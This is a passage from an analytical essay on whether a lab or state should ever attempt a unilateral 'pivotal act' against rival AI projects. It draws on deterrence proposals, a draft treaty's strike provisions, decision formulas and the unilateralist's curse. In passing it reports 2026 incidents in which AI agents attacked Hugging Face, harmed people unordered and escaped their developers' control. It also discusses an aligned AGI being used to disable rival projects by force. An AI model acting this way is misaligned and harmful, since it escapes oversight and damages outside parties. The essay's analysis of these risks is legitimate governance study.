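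A country could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, but either side might trick the sensors, and the country could secretly build other weapons without this limit. Or it could set its military data centres to shut down automatically if it struck first, but an enemy might then forge evidence of a strike to disable them.

These ideas are meant to prevent an attack, and most would be much weaker after one. A state's promises are more credible if it has a record of restraint, and a state that has just attacked its rivals has lost that record. Handing over chips does not depend on that record, so it may be the best offer a failed attacker could make. It is also one of the hardest offers to win domestic support for. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today.

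### Resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would prepare their societies to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI, with better cybersecurity, protected power grids, spare capacity and practice at working while systems are down.

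He bases this on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country permanent control. In February 2026, he expected the main danger to be a growing number of separate incidents, including AI systems that cause harm without anyone ordering it, possibly within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, which supports his view of the incidents but did not test his view of the pace.

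Resilience helps after a failed attack because it limits the victim's losses. A government whose hospitals and banks kept working can spend weeks finding out who was responsible. Mazarr compares this with the Cold War, when each side could absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate. But he also recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which makes it harder for a rival to watch them. A country that followed this advice could seem to be building in secret, and a country that had just been attacked would have even more reason to follow it.

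Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving it before deciding how to respond, instead of launching at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, and to keep the country's options open. It is not a plan for winning the race, and it would not slow AI development.

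A rival could mistake the proposal's preparations for an attempt to gain the upper hand, because many military defences have offensive uses. The proposal also offers little to people who think superintelligence will kill everyone, because it protects the laboratories they want to stop and makes a unilateral attempt more likely to fail. Resilience may therefore discourage some attackers, and it makes the aftermath less dangerous if one tries anyway, but it does not end the acute risk period.

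### Authorisation by agreement

Countries could instead agree in advance when force is allowed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts such a treaty. Its members would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI and allow inspections of all large groups of AI chips. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement.

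Article XII of the draft agreement covers "Protective Actions". Any member state may act if there is credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The target can be a member, a country outside the agreement, or a private group. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

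Force must be a last resort, so except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the attack to take territory or resources or to change a government, and it must stop once the threat has ended. As soon as security permits, it must publicly explain its purpose, name the activities and sites it is targeting, and say what would make it stop attacking.

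In return, the other members promise not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression and not to retaliate or impose sanctions. The Council reviews each attack afterwards. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can require the attacker to accept closer monitoring or give up AI hardware, or it can call for sanctions.

The Council's members collectively authorise a set of rules, but they do not have to approve each attack beforehand. A single government can still judge the evidence and act on its own. This allows a quick response, but a government acting in bad faith could use the same freedom. The review might also be weak in the most important cases. The Council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection, and if it also needed consensus to condemn an attack, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

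Among members, a failed attack under these rules should still cause less anger than a unilateral one. The attacker has already stopped its own frontier development and let inspectors verify this, so a bid for dominance is a less likely explanation. In the earlier example of trust, observers' belief in the attacker's good motives fell from 70 per cent to 32, because they thought a state seeking dominance was five times as likely to attack as one with good motives. If the rules cut that ratio to 1.5, the belief would fall only to 61 per cent. The rules also require a state accused of breaking the agreement to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, which may prevent some attacks based on bad intelligence.

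A country outside the agreement has not promised to accept any of this. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. Scher and his co-authors also appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but governments have often rejected that argument for attacks on unfinished programmes. In 1981, for example, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak.

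Scher and colleagues cite several attacks as precedents, including the US and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The two governments said they were enforcing Security Council resolutions, but this claim to be acting for the international community did not make Iraq more cooperative. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years. The bombing of Iran in 2025 did not make Iran more cooperative either.

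Two features of Article XII could even make an outsider's response worse. First, the public statement reassures members but removes the silence that allowed Assad not to respond. Second, a failed attack leaves the threat in place, so members are still permitted to attack and the outsider has good reason to expect another attempt. States that withdraw from the agreement would be in the same position, because the draft keeps them subject to Article XII.

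An outsider's response would probably depend on its strength. A small country facing both the United States and China would gain little by retaliating. It could not easily buy new chips, since members would refuse to sell them, and its best options would be to give in or rebuild in secret. Russia would be much more dangerous, because it has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against any member and would know from the attacker's public statement which one to blame.

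## When a failed attempt is worse than never trying

Even if a failed unilateral attempt leaves the world worse off than if nobody had tried, the attempt was not necessarily a bad choice. Critics often treat these as the same claim. Surgeons sometimes recommend an operation that will kill the patient if it goes wrong, because the patient will probably die without it. Retaliation, secrecy, racing and distrust are all reasons to think a failed attempt makes things worse. Judging whether the attempt was a bad choice also requires estimating how likely it was to succeed, how much good success would have done, and what would have happened without it.

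### The chance of success an attempt needs

Let a be the chance of a good long-run outcome if the attempt succeeds, b the chance if nobody makes one, and f the chance after a failure. The baseline b covers every way things could go well without an attempt, including treaties, regulation, and the possibility that alignment turns out to be easier than pessimists think. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the overall chance of a good outcome is pa + (1 − p)f. The attempt beats the baseline when

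pa + (1 − p)f > b, or in other words p > (b − f)/(a − f).

The top of the fraction is what failure costs compared with never trying. The bottom is the difference between succeeding and failing. Here are three invented cases, all with a at 0.9:

| Outlook without an attempt | b | f | Chance of success needed | Chance needed if failure left no hope (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.3 | 33 per cent | 56 per cent |
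| Bleak | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 75 per cent | 89 per cent |

Failure makes matters worse in every row, so the first claim is true. Yet an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success would be worth making in the bleak case and a mistake in the other two. The last column shows why evidence about backlash rarely persuades a pessimist. Even if failure destroyed all remaining hope, someone who puts b at 0.1 would need only an 11 per cent chance of success to justify an attempt.

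The first claim could also be false. If a failed attempt frightened governments into a treaty they would otherwise have refused, f would be higher than b, and any attempt would pass the test. The Cuban missile crisis gives this idea some support, but only if the attacker and the victim come to fear the same danger.

A value of 0.9 for a is generous, because a successful attacker would hold enormous power and might use it badly. If a were 0.6, the attempt in the even case would need a 67 per cent chance of success instead of 33 per cent. In the bleak case, the required chance would rise only from 6 to 9 per cent, so doubts about the attacker would also do little to change a pessimist's mind.

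The formula includes only the long-run outcome. Deaths caused by an attempt matter only if they change that outcome, and the law has no weight. Someone can therefore accept the arithmetic and still refuse to attack on moral or legal grounds.

### The cost of holding the plan

If Critch is right that the intention alone does harm, an actor is worse off for having a plan even if it never carries it out.

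To include this cost, let h be the amount by which holding an unused plan lowers the chance of a good outcome, and r the probability that the actor ever carries it out. Adopting the plan is then worthwhile only if

(1 − r)(b − h) + r[pa + (1 − p)f] > b,

which rearranges to

p > [b − f + h(1 − r)/r]/(a − f).

If holding the plan lowers the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points, and the actor has a one-in-ten chance of ever using it, the extra term is 0.02 × 9, or 0.18. The chance of success needed rises from 33 to 63 per cent in the even case and from 6 to 27 per cent in the bleak one. In the good case it rises to 120 per cent, so even certain success would not justify the plan. The effect is large because, nine times out of ten, the plan does harm without ever being used.

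Critch's point about intentions is therefore a better argument against a pessimist than the prospect of backlash, unless h is tiny. Nobody has measured h. If laboratories already race as hard as they can, as one of his readers thought, h might be only a fifth of a percentage point, and the figure for the bleak case would be 8 per cent.

Another reader suggested a compromise in which a group that had built a safe AGI would first try to persuade governments to act, and would shut down other projects itself only if the governments refused. Someone answered that the group would still have to decide when to stop persuading. If it calculated that it should stop early, the compromise would amount to the original plan. Rivals who heard of the compromise would presumably realize this, so the fallback would do much of the same harm as a firm intention to shut them down.

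### Wentworth's challenge to Critch

In 2022, Critch accepted much of the case for drastic action, including the danger that other projects pose once one group has a safe AGI. He denied that the first builder must therefore stop them by force. He argued that long before a company has AGI, it will develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

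John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would have this effect. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter a pathogen, often to make it more infectious or deadly, in order to study it. He wrote that the world had seen alarming results and had plenty of ideas for regulation, but still had not banned the work. He granted that the comparison was imperfect, but he thought AI would be harder to ban. People know what a plague looks like, but the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and AI has a giant industry behind it, which gain-of-function research does not.

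Wentworth then argued that an opponent of acting alone has to show either that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would not lower the chance of extinction much more than aiming for joint action would. He thought Critch had shown neither, since Critch had listed the problems with one option without comparing it to the other. Critch replied that Wentworth was ignoring the fear and panic that a project planning such an act would cause along the way. Wentworth said that he had allowed for those reactions and still thought acting alone was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed.

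Wentworth was right that the options have to be compared, and the formula is one way to do it, but his estimate doesn't settle the comparison. Suppose that a unilateral attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and a treaty only a 0.1 per cent chance. If b is 0.5, because alignment may prove manageable, and f is 0.3, the attempt would need a 33 per cent chance of success, far more than it has. Its hundredfold advantage over a treaty is enough to justify it only if nothing except a treaty or an attack can save humanity. Wentworth's conclusion therefore depends on a very low b, which is what is disputed.

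Looking back on the year after the exchange, he said he should probably lose some credit for his prediction, because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though he still did not expect a ban. Another participant thought American restrictions on selling AI chips to China had already shown that governments would treat AI differently from risky biology. A third suggested this was because Covid had, if anything, strengthened governments relative to their citizens, whereas a sufficiently powerful AI could threaten governments themselves. However, chip controls are a way of competing, and a government can take AI very seriously without wanting anyone to stop developing it.

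Gain-of-function research has also become a less discouraging example. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a new policy. The order applies to one country's funding and came five years after a pandemic that killed millions, so it supports only a modest increase in b.

Wentworth also defended pivotal acts against a critic who had compared them to releasing a virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. He proposed a closer analogy, a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He thought one should obviously release it if it worked as advertised, because official approval would take at least a decade and people would die in the meantime. But assuming that the virus works as advertised means setting p to 1, and then an attempt passes the test whenever a is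 greater than b. The analogy leaves out the possibility of failure, which was most of what Critch was worried about.

Another participant's scenario instead removes the uncertainty about b by having an aligned AGI tell its makers that a rival project is one day behind and has got alignment wrong. With b near zero, almost any chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. Real developers wouldn't know either fact for certain, and they would be relying on their own AGI for both.

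### Pivotal processes and Yudkowsky's answer

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that the world needs a large change of course, but that many institutions should each bring about part of it, which he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable hardware with electromagnetic pulses wherever a rogue AI seems to be running. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the network on everybody, but several states and companies could reach the same result through a pivotal process by separately designing, building and installing the devices in their own territory.

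He argued that attempting such a network would be safer because the work could proceed piece by piece. It would also be easier, since no group would keep alarming the others by preparing to change the whole world alone, and no laboratory would have to be staffed with people willing to do so. He left open whether the network would make the world safe, and he did not claim that humanity would manage the coordination.

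In the formula, the advantage of a pivotal process is mostly that f is higher. A half-finished network still gives some countries better security, and nobody's laboratories have been destroyed. If failure leaves the world about where it would have been without the attempt, then b − f is close to zero and even a small chance of success justifies trying. The main loss would be time, which might matter a great deal if AGI were near.

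Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse devices and monitor every computer on Earth. He wanted to know what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed it, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. He said nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

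The answer is persuasive about the example. Other readers asked how the network would recognise a rogue AI. If it reacted too readily, it would shut down ordinary computers, and if it waited for clear evidence, it could miss a rogue AI. One reader asked what the network would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia if those countries had not joined. Disabling the hardware without their agreement would be an attack on a foreign power, whoever had built the devices. A shared plan can therefore involve the same use of force as a unilateral one, at least against those who stay outside it.

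But the answer does not rule out that it matters who uses the force, and Yudkowsky has since drawn that distinction himself. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes gathering the specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this involves force, but says the force is predictable and avoidable because countries know the rules beforehand and can follow them. A treaty that several states negotiate and enforce looks very much like a pivotal process, and it is specific enough to answer some of the questions he put to Critch.

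Yudkowsky remains pessimistic about b. He told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. A b that low reduces the chance of success an attack needs. He nevertheless rejects unlawful violence because shutting down a single company, researcher or national data centre would not change the overall course, according to a published summary of his essay. An attack that leaves every other project running may not have even the small chance of success it needs. His argument applies to what people can do now, and does not rule out the case in *AGI Ruin*, where the first builder has an AI powerful enough to stop everyone.

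Critch's own expectations may not be much higher. When Yudkowsky told him that getting humanity to develop emergency shutdown tools was obviously impossible in real life, Critch replied that, if he were betting from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side. He still thought it unproductive to give up on mainstream institutions. Someone with influence over governments can try to change b instead of only estimating it as a bettor would. MIRI acted as though it agreed in 2024, when it announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research.

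In the discussion of Critch's second essay, another participant objected that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. The participant's example was American regulators' refusal to allow many Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but let the virus spread undetected. Renouncing pivotal acts would make a project safer in the first sense, but possibly not in the second. Critics of unilateral attempts tend to focus on the harm a failure causes, measured by the difference between b and f, while defenders focus on b itself, because doing nothing leaves everyone with whatever danger already exists.

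### Whether the baseline improved in 2025 and 2026

If countries are bound to race, b depends almost entirely on alignment going well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could instead serve each country's own interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W is the advantage of winning over losing safely. In a catastrophe, everyone loses C.

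The model also has a setting for technological uncertainty. With this at a low level (0.1) and two equally capable states, their formula for when a joint pause is stable reduces to

C > 2.59W − 1.

If W is 0.7, neither state has a reason to break the pause as long as C is above 0.81. A state that expects its rival to race will pause anyway only if C is above 5.9. If C is between those figures, a state's decision to pause depends on whether it trusts its rival to do the same.

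Roussel and colleagues' formula shows one way f could fall below b, though they do not discuss failed attacks. Suppose that both states put C at 1.2, meaning that a catastrophe is 1.2 times as bad as a safe victory is good. They can keep up a pause while W is 0.7. If one of them then attacks the other's programme and fails, the victim will dread its rival's victory more. If W rises to 1 for both, the pause needs a C of at least 1.59, so racing becomes the only stable outcome even though the technology has not changed.

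The paper argues that states increasingly fear a loss of control. It cites expert warnings since 2023, the Bletchley summit that year, and the AI safety institutes governments set up afterwards. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. In the institute's polling, 64 per cent of Americans thought developers should wait until superintelligence was demonstrably safe and controllable.

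This evidence is weaker than it looks. It shows what researchers and the public feared, but the model depends on what governments feared, which can differ. One of the paper's examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The paper also acknowledges that competition still dominates. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

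The first steps towards cooperation in 2026, including the talks between Washington and Beijing and the arrival of outside assessors at two leading laboratories, are better grounds for raising b. Yudkowsky and Wentworth would probably have thought some of these steps unlikely in 2022. A MIRI memo updated on 13 October argues that China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance.

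However, none of these steps limited anyone's AI development. The year's rogue-AI incidents push b in both directions. They made regulation more likely, but they also showed that leading companies could not always control the systems they already had, which makes a good outcome without regulation less likely. The chance of cooperation seems to have risen during 2026 from a very low level, but it is harder to say whether b as a whole rose.

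Even modest progress would be a strong reason against a unilateral attempt, because a failed attempt would probably undo it. Suppose new cooperation raises b from 0.1 to 0.3, while f stays at 0.05 because an attack would end the cooperation. The required chance of success then rises from 6 to 29 per cent. An actor that made its plan when b was very low, and did not revise it, could go ahead with an attempt that no longer met the actor's own threshold.

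### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation so far assumes a single actor with correct estimates, but several laboratories and governments might be able to make an attempt, and each would rely on its own estimates. One of Critch's readers suggested that a team deciding whether to act should simply weigh the risk that its own AI is unaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect systematic bias. Even if teams have no such bias, the group as a whole can still act too often.

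Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take some step alone, and each independently estimates its value. Some estimates are too high and others too low, with no overall bias. If the step is harmful, it still goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates it badly enough, even if the average estimate is sensible. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overvalued the item. The paper's historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and it took only one person who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

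If each of N actors has probability q of wrongly judging the act worthwhile, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With five actors and q at 10 per cent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41 per cent, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of five risky projects. The group is this likely to make it even though each actor is 90 per cent likely to decide correctly.

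The curse also makes failure more likely than the actor expects. In the even case from the table, an attempt needs a 33 per cent chance of success. Suppose the true chance is 20 per cent and five actors each estimate it, with errors that follow a bell curve and give each actor a one-in-ten chance of an estimate above 33 per cent. An actor with an estimate that high will on average believe it has about a 38 per cent chance of success, so it expects a 62 per cent chance of failure when the true figure is 80 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five acts is 41 per cent. If the first attempt prevents any others, the chance of a failed attempt is therefore 0.41 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. An actor that considered only its own one-in-ten chance of acting would have put it at 8 per cent.

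The same selection effect applies to every other quantity in the formula. The actor that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates b, expects the mildest backlash, or has the most faith in its own use of power. Since a single actor is enough to make an attempt, the danger grows as more actors become capable of one.

These figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. But safety-minded people in different laboratories read the same essays and often know one another, so they may well be right or wrong together. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance that someone acted would be 10 per cent instead of 41. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, but a shared mistake would be harder for any of them to notice.

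Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something that needs everyone's agreement. If a treaty requires five signatures and each government has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is again 41 per cent. Pivotal processes that need everyone's consent face this problem. Critch's version partly avoids it, because several states and companies can each install their own part of a system without waiting for all the others to agree.

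### A rule of restraint

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". They say that when any member of a group could take or spoil a step for the common good, each should become less willing to do so alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often.

The simplest approach is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning until they agree. This would be almost impossible for a plan to shut down rivals, because telling the rivals would expose it. A laboratory could consult outsiders it trusts, but they would probably share many of its beliefs.

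An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anybody. It asks what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, since only then is its own judgement decisive. If four other competent groups have looked at similar evidence and declined, the fifth has probably overestimated something. In one version of the model, where the typical error is as large as the typical value of the act, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but one of four actors should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. According to the paper, people are unlikely to do this calculation well. A group convinced that extinction is near may have particular trouble taking others' caution as evidence.

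Under the last approach, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought", people keep their opinion but don't act on it. They can defer to existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If five actors each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the act, the chance that a majority approves it is less than 1 per cent, while the chance that at least one favours it is 41 per cent, which is enough when any of them can act alone. A group can also agree to wait until it has a procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety at a conference the following February.

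The rule is fairly clear for a laboratory, since the law already forbids it to attack its competitors, but less clear for a government. According to the paper, where no international law applies, deferring to national law leaves the same problem between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the idea will be the one to allow it. International law restricts the use of force, but it has no court that a great power must obey.

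In a vote on shutting down AI projects, the laboratories able to do it would be voting on their own destruction, so a majority against might reflect self-interest rather than judgement. The paper's model leaves this out by assuming that everyone cares only about the common good and that who acts makes no difference. The paper does discuss who should vote. A ballot limited to those with the necessary power would exclude anyone who had chosen not to develop that power because they thought the idea dangerous, and it might also exclude billions of people who would live with the result.

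Objectors say that mavericks have often been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that universal conformity would not clearly have improved on history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that some extra unilateralism was useful. A better reason for caution about AI is that a mistake could be harder to correct. If Ellsberg had misjudged the public interest, his country could still have debated the war and changed its policy. After a failed attempt to stop all AI development, rivals might be hiding their work, racing each other and refusing to sign any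 agreement.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects every kind of agent, because agents who understand their situation can allow for it, as sensible bidders do at an auction. The original paper recommends the same correction. But the correction works best when an actor knows how many others could have acted and how they decided. No laboratory or government is known to have made a unilateral attempt to end AI risk, but that may only be because none of them has yet had an AI that could do it, rather than because they all judged it unwise.
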